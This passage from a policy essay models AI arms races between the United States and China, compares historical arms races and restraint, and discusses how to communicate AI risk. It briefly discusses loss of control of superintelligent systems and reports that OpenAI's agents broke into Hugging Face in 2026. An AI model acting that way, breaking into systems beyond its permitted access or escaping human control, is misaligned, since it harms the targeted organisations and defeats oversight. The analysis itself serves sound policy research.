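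Naming a rival mainly raises L. If D is 60, V stays at 10 and only L doubles, the highest chance of the rival racing that a state can tolerate without racing itself falls from 25 to 11 per cent. Naming a rival also makes people think the rival is more likely to be racing, as Einstein's letter did with Germany. Two states that would both prefer restraint can start a race by mistake if each thinks the other has, say, a 30 per cent chance of racing.

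Persuading governments that the prize is smaller can help as much as frightening them. If D stays at 20 but V and L fall from 10 to 6, each state again wants to match the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) take this approach in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that it is not obvious that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage.

### If winning means dominance

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and assume that states are well informed and care above all about their own survival. They argue that under these assumptions, a race would be extremely dangerous for three reasons. A rival might attack before the project was finished, as Futerman had warned in his reply to Aschenbrenner. A system that could defeat any army would be just as threatening if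 its makers lost control of it. And if they kept control, the few people in charge of it might be able to take over their own country.

In the game, whatever raises V also raises D. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma and will race only if they expect others to. But it isn't enough for V and D to rise together. If racing alone carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster, D has to rise by nine points to cancel out each extra point of V. Katzke and Futerman would probably answer that the chance is much higher. At 50 per cent, one extra point of D would cancel out one extra point of V.

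They also argue that states could cooperate even if they can't check on each other perfectly. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1, and a state should restrain itself unless it thinks its rival is more than 89 per cent likely to race. They say that the wider the gap between those two outcomes, the less confident a state needs to be that its rival will restrain itself. This is true if the gap widens because disaster looks worse, but not if it widens because losing looks worse. Doubling L in the game above widens the gap from 16 to 20, but a state then needs more confidence in its rival.

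### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

David Tan, a finance researcher, reaches a bleaker conclusion in *The Suicide Region* (2025). He asks why the United States and China are speeding up AI development while admitting that it could end in catastrophe. He assumes that the winner takes almost everything and that a disaster would hurt both states equally, whichever caused it.

Suppose a state is deciding whether to deploy AGI first or let its rival do so. With probability π the AGI is safe and the leader gains its value, V. Otherwise both states lose D. The leader also pays a development cost, I.

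- The leader expects πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- The follower expects −(1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares them. The state deploys as soon as πV is greater than I, however terrible the disaster would be.

Suppose π is 80 per cent, I is 10 and D is 100. Each state will deploy once AGI is worth 12.5, although the expected benefit does not cover the expected cost of disaster until AGI is worth 37.5. Tan calls the range between those values the suicide region. If D doubles, the top of the range rises to 62.5 and the bottom stays at 12.5. A worse disaster therefore makes the suicide region bigger, as Tan says. It does not make states deploy any sooner, but more of the deployments they would have made anyway are self-destructive.

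The risk of disaster affects each state's choice in the two-state game because staying out lowers its probability, from 20 to 10 per cent if the rival is racing. If the probability were 10 per cent with one racer or two, staying out against a racing rival would prevent nothing and bring an expected loss of 0.9L, so a state in that position would always race. Each state's choice therefore depends heavily on whether a second racer adds to the danger. It probably does, since competitors who feel hurried have less time for testing.

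Tan also leaves out the possibility that both states wait. His 2026 revision, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, contrasts his model with the one in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, where Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from AI escaping control exceeds the advantage of coming first. Tan says they study the choice before a race begins, while he assumes the race is already under way. His model therefore describes well two governments that have stopped expecting restraint from each other, but it can't show whether they were right to stop. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding existential risk to a series of race games could create conditions for cooperation.

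In one part of Tan's model, a frightening warning does speed up the race. Suppose each state thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's, though at least one of them must be wrong. Going first then has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium, equal to D multiplied by the difference in safety. A state that thinks its own AI is 90 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's 80 per cent gains an extra 10 by going first if D is 100, and an extra 20 if D is 200. Altman and Musk reasoned much like this about Google when they founded OpenAI.

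For the same reason, Tan expects that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself and might speed it up. He thinks it would help only if it led governments to change what the winner and loser get. One way is to guarantee the loser a share of the benefits. With D at 100 in the example above, a share of 40 per cent would remove the suicide region. Another is to require a deposit from whoever deploys first, which they would forfeit if independent experts had not certified the system as safe. Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be twice D, and admits that nobody could pay this if D were the cost of global ruin.

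### Information and safety research

Warnings often include claims about how far a rival has got. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) studied the effects of such information in one of the first formal models of an AI race. They assume that every team builds AI and chooses only how careful to be. A team's score is its skill minus its safety precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The less careful the winner is, the more likely a disaster.

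In the model, teams are safest when none of them knows its own skill or anyone else's. Suppose two teams each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster, and differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as giving up all precautions. The chance of disaster is then zero if the teams know nothing, 33 per cent if each knows only its own skill, and 42 per cent if both know everything. A leading team that learns its rival is close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead. If each team considers losing only half as bad as a disaster, the last two figures fall to 19 and 23 per cent.

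Knowing more about a rival can sometimes make a race safer. Trager and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much effort into speed and too little into safety, and that one that learns it is far behind may give up. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out the choice not to build at all. In the two-state game with D at 60, a state needs reliable evidence that its rival is holding back.

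Making the technology safer can backfire too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that choose between deploying a technology early and waiting until they understand its risks. In this model, if states are holding back from the riskiest versions, research that makes those versions safer may tempt them to go ahead, and the added risk can cancel out or exceed the safety benefit.

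The same thing can happen in the two-state game. Suppose V and L are 10, D is 60 and both states are restraining, so there is no chance of disaster. Researchers then halve the danger, to 5 per cent if one state races and 10 per cent if both do. Racing against a rival that restrains now has a payoff of 6.5 instead of 3, and racing becomes best whatever the rival does. Both states therefore race, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 10 per cent. If they had already been racing, the same research would have halved the risk.

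Stafford and colleagues also find that narrowing the gap between rivals can lower or raise the risk, depending on how hostile they are. If they are bitter enemies and the state behind still has a reasonable chance of winning, it may gamble on an unsafe system, and the risk falls if it catches up. If they are only moderately hostile, the state behind waits, and the risk rises when it catches up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* mentions only the danger of closely matched competitors, not the case where catching up lowers the risk.

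### What the game leaves out

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar game in more detail. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and it allows for one state being ahead. If neither state is ahead, the winner takes everything, and both states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, the paper's formulas allow a stable mutual pause once losing control looks about 1.6 times as bad as winning looks good. A state would pause while its rival raced only if that ratio reached almost nine.

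Their model also has an outcome that does not appear when the two states are equal. The leader pauses because it fears disaster and is confident of winning anyway, and the state behind takes the chance to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because experts, voters and governments have grown more worried since 2023. But they are careful to add that this assumes the other variables stay the same. They may not have. Over the same period, politicians and executives have also come to think that AI is a bigger prize, partly because of the same evidence. If so, the world may have been moving from the first row of the table to the third and not to the second. (Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.)

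Real governments differ from the players in all these models in several ways:

- **Domestic politics.** A president may care more about the next election than about a disaster in ten years, and an air force or a laboratory may gain from a programme even if the country does not.
- **Companies.** They can race without any government deciding to, and they gain from winning without bearing most of the cost of a disaster. There are also more than two of them, which usually makes restraint harder.
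- **Repeated play.** States deal with each other for decades, so one that cheats today risks losing the other's cooperation later. This normally makes restraint easier, but not if the first cheat can win for good, as Aschenbrenner fears with superintelligence.

The two-state game also assumes that both governments believe the same things. Suppose a warning convinces only one of them that D is 60, while the other still thinks it is 20. The unconvinced government will race whatever the other does. The convinced one, if it knows this, will race too, because racing gives it −12 and holding back gives it −15.

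## What separates the cases that ended in racing from those that ended in restraint

In these cases, governments tended to give up technologies they could do without, though no single condition explains every outcome. The more they expected to gain from a technology, the better they had to be able to check each other's compliance before giving it up.

| Case | Named threat | Expected military advantage | Could rivals check? | Who controlled the issue | Outcome |
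|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic bomb, 1939–45 | Germany | Very large | No | President, then army | Mistaken race |
| Atomic control talks, 1945–46 | The bomb | Very large | Only with inspectors | National leaders | Race |
| British and US germ weapons, 1934–45 | Germany | Uncertain | No | Defence officials | Mistaken race |
| US germ weapons, 1969 | The weapons | Small | No | White House | Restraint |
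| Soviet germ weapons, 1970s | United States | Some | No | Defence ministry | Secret build-up |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Soviet Union | Very large | By satellite from 1960 | White House, Congress, air force | Race, mistaken at first |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | No single warning | Small | Partly | National leaders | Restraint |
| Hacking, from 1983 | Foreign states | Large | No | NSA and Pentagon | Race |
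| Open-air nuclear tests, 1954–63 | Fallout | Moderate | Yes, from outside | National leaders | Partial restraint |
| INF missiles, 1981–87 | Nuclear war | Limited | Yes, with inspectors | National leaders | Restraint until 2019 |
| CFCs, 1974–87 | The chemicals | None | Yes, by measuring the air | Civilian agencies | Restraint |
| AI, 2014–26 | AI and China | Very large | Poorly | Companies and White House | Race, modest restraint |

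### Naming a rival

Most warnings about an enemy were followed by races, and most warnings about the technology itself were followed by restraint. But a government may still make policy against an enemy that the warning left out. The main exception to the pattern is the scientists' campaign of 1945 and 1946, which warned about the bomb itself when the American government already had a rival in mind. Reagan also accepted that nuclear war could destroy everyone, and he responded with a missile defence programme.

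A warning that names an enemy can still lead to restraint. Kennedy wanted the test ban partly because he feared a Chinese bomb, and Meselson argued that American germ weapons research would help poorer countries threaten American cities. Fear of a third country can favour restraint because a race between the leading countries may help that country catch up.

Rivalry alone cannot explain why some cases ended in racing and others in restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals throughout the period from 1957 to 1972. They raced to build missiles, but they also gave up open-air nuclear tests, nuclear weapons in orbit and, on paper, germ weapons. The defence website War on the Rocks argues that arms control has been possible both when relations were tense and when they were better.

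### What governments expected to gain

Governments raced for weapons they expected to give them a large advantage, such as atomic bombs, long-range missiles and hacking tools, and mostly gave up weapons that offered less. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes the same point about chemical and biological weapons, which were unreliable and hard to control.

This argument can easily become circular if a weapon is judged useless because everyone has given it up. American germ weapons had just been shown to work when Nixon renounced them, but the United States did not need them because it had nuclear weapons.

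In almost every case of restraint, governments or companies had a substitute for what they gave up. Nuclear weapons could deter an attack without germ weapons, and ordinary missiles could hit the same targets as bombs in orbit. When nuclear tests in the atmosphere were banned, weapons designers could still test underground. Submarines and bombers could reach the targets of the missiles banned in 1987, and chemical companies could develop replacements for CFCs. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences fits less well, unless the threat of retaliation counts as a substitute for defence.

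Having a substitute is not enough to ensure restraint, though. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too, and it expanded its germ weapons programme just as the Americans closed theirs. The United States already had more than a thousand bombers when it hurried to build missiles. Governments also sometimes race for prestige, as the United States did to the Moon.

### Information and inspection

Poor information about a rival helped start all the mistaken races, but it does not explain why they continued. The Americans kept building the atomic bomb after they learned that Germany did not have one, and kept adding missiles after satellites disproved the missile gap.

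Governments could also end the uncertainty by showing each other what they have. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that governments usually refuse because inspectors would see too much besides the weapons. One of its examples is Iraq before the 2003 invasion. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, but he obstructed inspectors at his palaces and at the office responsible for both hiding weapons and protecting him. He feared that the inspectors would help the United States overthrow him, and the CIA had in fact placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of guilt.

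The difficulty of verifying compliance also limited arms agreements between the world wars. The great powers capped their large warships, which spies could count, but not their air and ground forces. Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses, while France would not trust Germany without inspections.

Coe and Vaynman's model shows how the temptation to cheat affects the amount of checking a deal needs. Suppose a state has promised not to arm but can try in secret, at a cost of k and with a chance λ of success in any one period. If the attempt fails, its rival still has a chance τ of detecting it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the state keeps its promise if

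[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

S is the reward for compliance, which the state loses once its cheating is discovered, and G is its gain from the new weapons. Suppose λ is 10 per cent, S is 10 and k is 1. If G is 20, the state complies even if nobody is watching. If G is 60, it complies only if its rival has at least about a 44 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If G is 100, that chance must be about 89 per cent.

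This fits the cases fairly well. Germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so the United States could give them up without inspecting anyone. Atomic bombs were worth far more in 1946, and the Soviet Union would not accept the inspections the American plan required. Coe and Vaynman think better satellites explain why the superpowers could limit missile launchers in 1972, after an earlier proposal for a freeze had failed.

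Some technologies are harder to inspect than others. *Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, classifies 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell them from civilian versions and how widely armies and businesses use them. Wide use makes inspection more dangerous for the country being inspected, because an inspector who comes to look at one thing will learn about many others.

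| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | Long-range missiles: best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection |
| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, hacking tools and space weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". Germ weapons are a partial exception to the importance of inspections, because governments agreed to ban them without any. The United States kept the agreement, but the Soviet Union broke it. Inspections matter most for countries that still want the weapon.

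### Who was in charge

Many of the races were under military control, but a race can happen without it. After 1946 a civilian commission built America's atomic bombs, NASA ran the race to the Moon, and Altman and Musk founded OpenAI to compete with Google. Military control doesn't seem to make a race much more likely to start, but it does seem to make one more secret and harder to stop.

Governments also restrained themselves when their armed forces influenced the decision. The American Joint Chiefs accepted the test ban because they could keep testing underground, and they did not fight hard for germ weapons. What the military demands in return for accepting restraint may matter more than whether it controls the decision.

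### Sears's three variables

Sears's first variable is the stability of the distribution of power. It fits the failure of atomic control in 1946, when one country had the bomb and another was determined to get it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a similar argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. But the variable fits two other cases poorly. The INF Treaty came while Soviet power was declining, and the Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme during a period of rough nuclear equality.

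The interests of domestic groups help explain nearly every case, from Ovchinnikov's request for money to DuPont's support for limits on CFCs. This breadth is also a weakness, because a historian can look back at any decision and find someone who gained from it. Sears's variable would be more useful if it could predict which group would win.

Leaders' beliefs clearly mattered in 1987, because Gorbachev accepted terms that earlier Soviet leaders had rejected. But beliefs are hard to use for prediction, since few people foresaw Gorbachev. Reagan's missile defence programme is also a problem for Sears's argument, because Reagan believed the humanity narrative too.

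*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work and puts more weight on timing. The same author's *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* explains that people disagreed about the danger of nuclear weapons when they were new, and that by the time most people recognised it, governments had come to depend on them. Nuclear weapons also seemed to make major wars less frequent, while making the worst war far more destructive. Each generation could reasonably hope that the disaster would happen to somebody else. This is a better explanation of why countries kept nuclear weapons than of why they first built them.

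*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) finds a deeper obstacle in the system of sovereign states. Taking the possible end of humanity seriously raises doubts about whether separate states can provide security at all, so officials prefer to treat the danger as one states can live with indefinitely. This explanation fits the atomic talks of the 1940s. But governments can sometimes remove a danger without changing the state system, as they did by phasing out CFCs.

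### Mistaken races and bad decisions

A state's decision to race can be reasonable even if it rests on a mistake. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous*, Glaser (2004) thinks a state should build more arms if that is the best way to protect itself in its situation, even if this might provoke a war. Otherwise, he calls the build-up suboptimal, because it makes the state less safe and war needlessly likely.

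Thomas Pankratz reviewed Glaser's article for the Austrian Defence Ministry. He reports that Glaser examined the German navy and army before 1914, the Japanese and American navies between the wars, and American nuclear forces in the Cold War, and found that nearly all the states had armed suboptimally. Pankratz objects that Glaser's analysis assumes great powers of similar strength and leaves out smaller countries. He also notes that earlier empirical research mostly examined whether arms races and wars occur together, which does little to explain what starts the races.

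Glaser's test gives different results for the two best-known mistaken races. The Manhattan Project was arguably the best choice on the evidence available in 1941, as even Belfield accepts. The Kennedy administration's decision to settle on 1,000 Minuteman missiles was probably suboptimal, but the administration already knew that the missile gap was false. Better intelligence would therefore have prevented only some of the unnecessary arming.

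American analysts came to doubt that each superpower was building weapons simply in response to the other. War on the Rocks describes three Cold War studies, two of them highly classified, that grew out of concern that this assumption had led to bad policy. If domestic budgets and habits account for much of an arsenal, warnings about a rival have less effect than they seem to.

### How far to trust the pattern

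Twelve cases are too few to separate the effects of this many conditions, especially when several of them usually occur together. The cases are also famous ones, so they leave out most of the warnings that led to neither a race nor restraint. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* that self-replicating machines too small to see might destroy life on earth. No government started a crash programme to build them or signed a treaty to ban them.

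Research on securitization has the same bias. *Simultaneous Success and Failure* (2022) quotes Jan Ruzicka's complaint about a "near unanimous focus" on successful attempts, and examines Scotland, where efforts to present asylum seekers as a threat have in many respects failed. The cases here also include few warnings about a rival that really was far ahead or arming fast. In the 1930s Winston Churchill warned of German rearmament, and many people later concluded that Britain had armed too slowly.

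Vaynman and Volpe avoid part of this problem by covering every technology that meets their definition, including little-known ones. That makes their finding about inspection more reliable than any pattern in a dozen chosen cases. But they study agreements, not warnings, so they can't show whether a different warning would have changed anything.

Rivalry may also cause both the alarm and the race. *High vs. Low AGI* argues that strategic competition makes people more willing to accept security claims on many subjects, citing US visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as an example. If so, US hostility to China would have produced both the warnings about Chinese AI and the race, even if the warnings had no effect on the race.

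In several cases, including Einstein's letter and the missile gap, the warning probably changed only the timing or the size of the response. Timing can still matter a great deal, since an atomic bomb completed a year later would probably have come after the war with Japan ended. The ozone warning is the strongest evidence that a warning can change the outcome itself.

### Where AI fits in 2026

AI now meets most of the conditions common in the races. American leaders name China as the rival, expect an enormous advantage from winning and have nothing that could replace AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* compares AI with earlier arms control on eight dimensions and rates the prospects for controlling AI worse on most of them. The ratings are the author's judgements, but one is hard to dispute. Leading in AI brings prestige, so a government that holds back can look weak, whereas giving up germ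 weapons made Nixon look responsible.

It is less certain how large an advantage AGI would give the country that built it first. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or block its retaliation, so even a much stronger country could not invade that rival safely. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack a rival's AI programme because it fears an advantage that AI could never provide.

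Anyone can test a public AI model, but governments know much less about their rivals' unreleased ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that countries can easily fake AI progress and that others may waste a great deal trying to match it.

Sarah Kreps thinks this uncertainty is the main danger, and that a faster, more open race might be safer than a long period of guessing. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because competitors neglect safety. The missile gap supports Kreps's point that uncertainty causes mistakes, but the superpowers kept building after satellites had removed much of the uncertainty. If racing also makes accidents more likely, as Brundage says, a faster race seems a poor way to get better information.

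Vaynman and Volpe put AI in their dead zone because the same systems serve armies and businesses. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military AI is probably harder to check than biological weapons, since software is intangible and changes quickly. Limits on training the most powerful models look more promising, because that training takes huge numbers of chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty, although weaker predecessors did fail. It expresses cautious optimism about similar verification for AI that needs a great deal of computing power. A large data centre is easier to find than a hacking tool, but inspectors inside it might still learn military and commercial secrets.

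Coe and Vaynman's model also partly answers Aschenbrenner, who thought that no treaty on superintelligence could last because breaking it would be too easy. In the model, if each country could see at once that the other had resumed work, it could resume too and would be no worse off than without a treaty. This holds however large the prize is, provided that inspection reveals no other secrets. Nobody can yet inspect AI work that quickly or that safely.

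Private companies make AI different from nearly all the earlier cases. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that companies would keep competing even if governments settled their military rivalry, and that governments would keep competing even if companies agreed to slow down. CFCs are the nearest precedent, since American producers came to support international limits that would also bind their competitors. But OpenAI's whole business is AI, whereas DuPont made CFCs as a tiny part of its business. However, a government can inspect and regulate its own companies without a treaty, which it cannot do to a rival's army.

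In the 2025 collection, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, for example by giving it distinct hardware or watermarks that others could check. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets. The proposal could reduce fear of a hidden military programme, but it would do little about a civilian system that escaped human control.

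The danger that the winner of an AI race might lose control of its own system has only partial precedents, because in a nuclear race each country mainly fears the other's weapons. The closest comparison is fallout from nuclear tests, which harmed the countries that ran them. It gave Americans a reason to want fewer American tests whatever the Soviets did. But scientists could measure strontium from fallout in children's teeth, whereas experts still disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI. The attack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 gave governments a concrete case to examine, though it did little damage.

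Governments may also have a partial substitute for the AI they would give up. They could keep the kinds they already use and give up only systems that improve themselves without human direction, much as the 1963 test ban let them keep testing nuclear weapons underground. Amodei's proposed speed limits come close to this. Leaders would have to think that the AI they kept was good enough, and a president who says that "whoever wins AI, wins" probably doesn't think so.

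## What this implies for communicating AI risk

People who warn about AI can choose what to call the danger, whom to address and what to ask for. They cannot make AI easier to inspect, and they have limited influence over how much governments expect to gain from it. The evidence on these choices comes mostly from history, with a little from surveys. The best-supported advice is not to tell a government that a rival is racing unless there is good evidence that it is.

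### Saying little

The argument for keeping quiet is that warnings can be attention hazards. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) explains how talking about a danger can help an enemy even when all the facts are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many possible methods and must work out which is best. If a country's defence experts keep discussing viruses, they are telling him that viruses are more promising than explosives. He learns more from experts who are good at finding their own country's weak points.

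Zawahiri's memo about anthrax suggests that warnings about a weapon can lead a small group to pursue it. The evidence about states is thinner. In February 1950 Szilard explained on American radio how hydrogen bombs containing cobalt could produce enough fallout to kill everyone on earth, to show people where the arms race was heading. As far as anyone knows, no country has built such a bomb, although some analysts suspect that Russia considered cobalt for a nuclear torpedo it revealed in 2015.

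It is too late to hide the general idea that AI is powerful. The American and Chinese governments both have national plans for AI, so they would learn almost nothing from another speech about its power. Publicity might still affect voters. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that people who were more familiar with AI thought it more important for the United States to lead, after allowing for age, sex and education. But the survey cannot show that learning about AI caused this, because people who already cared about American leadership may have followed the news more closely.

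Staying silent about AI risk can also do harm. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide the policy. They expect this to speed up AI development, given technology companies' lobbying power and the Trump administration's views. Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an enemy who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable. Flyorov drew that conclusion in 1942, after Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission.

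The case for silence is much stronger for details than for the general danger. Someone can warn about AI and biological weapons without saying which germs an attacker should choose or claiming that the attack would be easy.

### Speaking for humanity

Futerman thinks experts should present advanced AI itself as a threat to everyone. He argues that governments that accept this will have a reason to restrain themselves jointly, and he counts the ozone and biological weapons treaties among the partial successes of this approach. He also thinks people worried about AI are better placed than the atomic scientists were in 1945, because they have more money and some hold influential government jobs. AI companies have also said publicly that their products might cause human extinction, so they would find it harder to deny the danger than oil companies did with climate change.

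The companies' admissions may help less than he hopes. Altman and Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023, but their companies kept building more powerful models. Governments have also accepted the danger in principle without limiting development, as they did at Bletchley.

Hobson and Corry worry about who will decide what protecting humanity requires if the appeal succeeds. They expect it to be a "global security elite" working within the existing hierarchy of states. They point to a 2019 paper in which Bostrom discussed worldwide surveillance as a way to stop individuals from using very destructive technologies. They also object that talk of a single humanity hides that some people create much more of the danger than others, and that some are more exposed to it.

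The United States and China build most of the leading AI models, so a treaty between them could protect other countries but could easily also keep those countries permanently behind. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly lets five countries keep weapons that it forbids to the rest. This is a better argument for giving other countries a say in an AI treaty, and a share of the benefits, than for not warning them. So far, warnings about AI have led mostly to voluntary promises, which are much weaker than global surveillance.

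Another objection is that frightening descriptions of AI make it more attractive. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 *Nature* editorial, argues that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it. The best evidence for this concerns companies. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI partly because they feared what Google might build. It is harder to find a government that began racing because someone warned it that AI could kill everyone.

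Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments, published in 2025, with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

### Speaking of national security

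Officials listen to warnings about national security, especially ones that mention China. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The article also cites a *New Yorker* report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided that this was just a sales pitch.

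There is a respectable case for using the language of national security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that measures a country takes for its own safety can also protect everyone else. For example, the United States might make AI companies guard their model weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of a model, to keep China from stealing them. That would also keep the weights away from terrorists. Similarly, a government worried about germ attacks on its own cities might require companies to check orders for synthetic DNA. Getting one government to act is also easier than getting all of them to agree. The United States gave up its germ weapons before any treaty required it to.

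Officials may hear a warning about AI as a call to race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of talking about an AI race and those of an actual race, which include cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They urged researchers to look for ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 paper, calling the idea that the United States and China are racing for a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge, also challenges the idea of a winner-takes-all contest between two superpowers.

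The claim that the Chinese government has staked everything on AGI can fairly be called "fiction". Transformer notes that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI, and that the government promises only to "explore development paths" towards it in its latest five-year plan. The word fits the competition between companies less well, because several heads of Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI and the best Chinese models are only months behind American ones.

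Race talk also reaches people in the rival country. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant at one meeting there said the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is only one person's account, but it is consistent with Beijing's use of the China passage in Amodei's September essay.

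A speaker can appeal to national security without naming a rival, because an AI system that escaped human control would endanger Americans wherever it was built. Katzke and Futerman argue in much this way when they tell officials that a race to superintelligence would make the United States less safe, and Meselson made much the same case about germ weapons. The drawback is that security agencies, though good at stopping theft, rely on secrecy that could also keep out the independent evaluators who check whether a model is safe.

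### Jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about harms closer to people's own lives. In October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online to find out which messages about AI would make people most likely to take political action, such as signing a petition. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four random messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times.

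In a survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest people. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked in the bottom two for most groups. The researchers think this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything they have experienced, but the survey did not test these explanations.

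Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, one at the campaign agency Blue State and one at the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They have an interest in showing that better messages can mobilise people. But they are worried about extinction themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to come last.

The method has larger limits. It ranks messages against each other, so a message could come last and still persuade people. Nobody checked whether respondents later signed a petition. The survey also took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, which made loss of control less abstract. Most importantly, the survey measured what might mobilise the public rather than what makes a government race. A few officials can approve a crash programme without any petition having reached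 them.

It is also unclear whether people who are worried about jobs and children will support limits on the most dangerous AI. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will create demand for wider rules. They found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. But an age limit on chatbots would not stop a company from building superintelligence. In the researchers' focus groups, people who feared for their jobs tended to think that retraining was their own responsibility.

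The campaign against nuclear fallout had an advantage here, because ending open-air tests removed the strontium from children's milk and slightly restrained the weapons programmes. The weakness of the approach was that most people lost interest in the bombs once the fallout stopped.

### Do race messages change public opinion?

Only one published experiment seems to have tested race messages about AI directly, and it is old. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report on American attitudes, describes how researchers told everyone in a survey that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

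- a nationalist article in which a security official said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China
- an article saying that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk
- an article with the same warning about war, but with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China. The Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The other two had little effect, and none of the three clearly increased support for cooperation.

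The result is mildly encouraging for people who warn that racing is dangerous, but it suggests that appealing to common humanity may not be enough. However, the two articles about war had different speakers as well as different messages, so the difference in their effects may have been due to Musk himself. Everyone in the experiment, including the people who read no article, had already heard that a race was under way. That may be why the nationalist article failed, and it means the experiment cannot show what happens when a speaker does not mention a race.

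The researchers also found almost no relationship between people's answers to the two questions. Many saw no conflict between building up military AI and cooperating with China to avoid an arms race. A speaker who wants restraint therefore has to explain that one policy makes the other harder. In the experiment, people who read the Musk article were more likely to see a conflict between the two.

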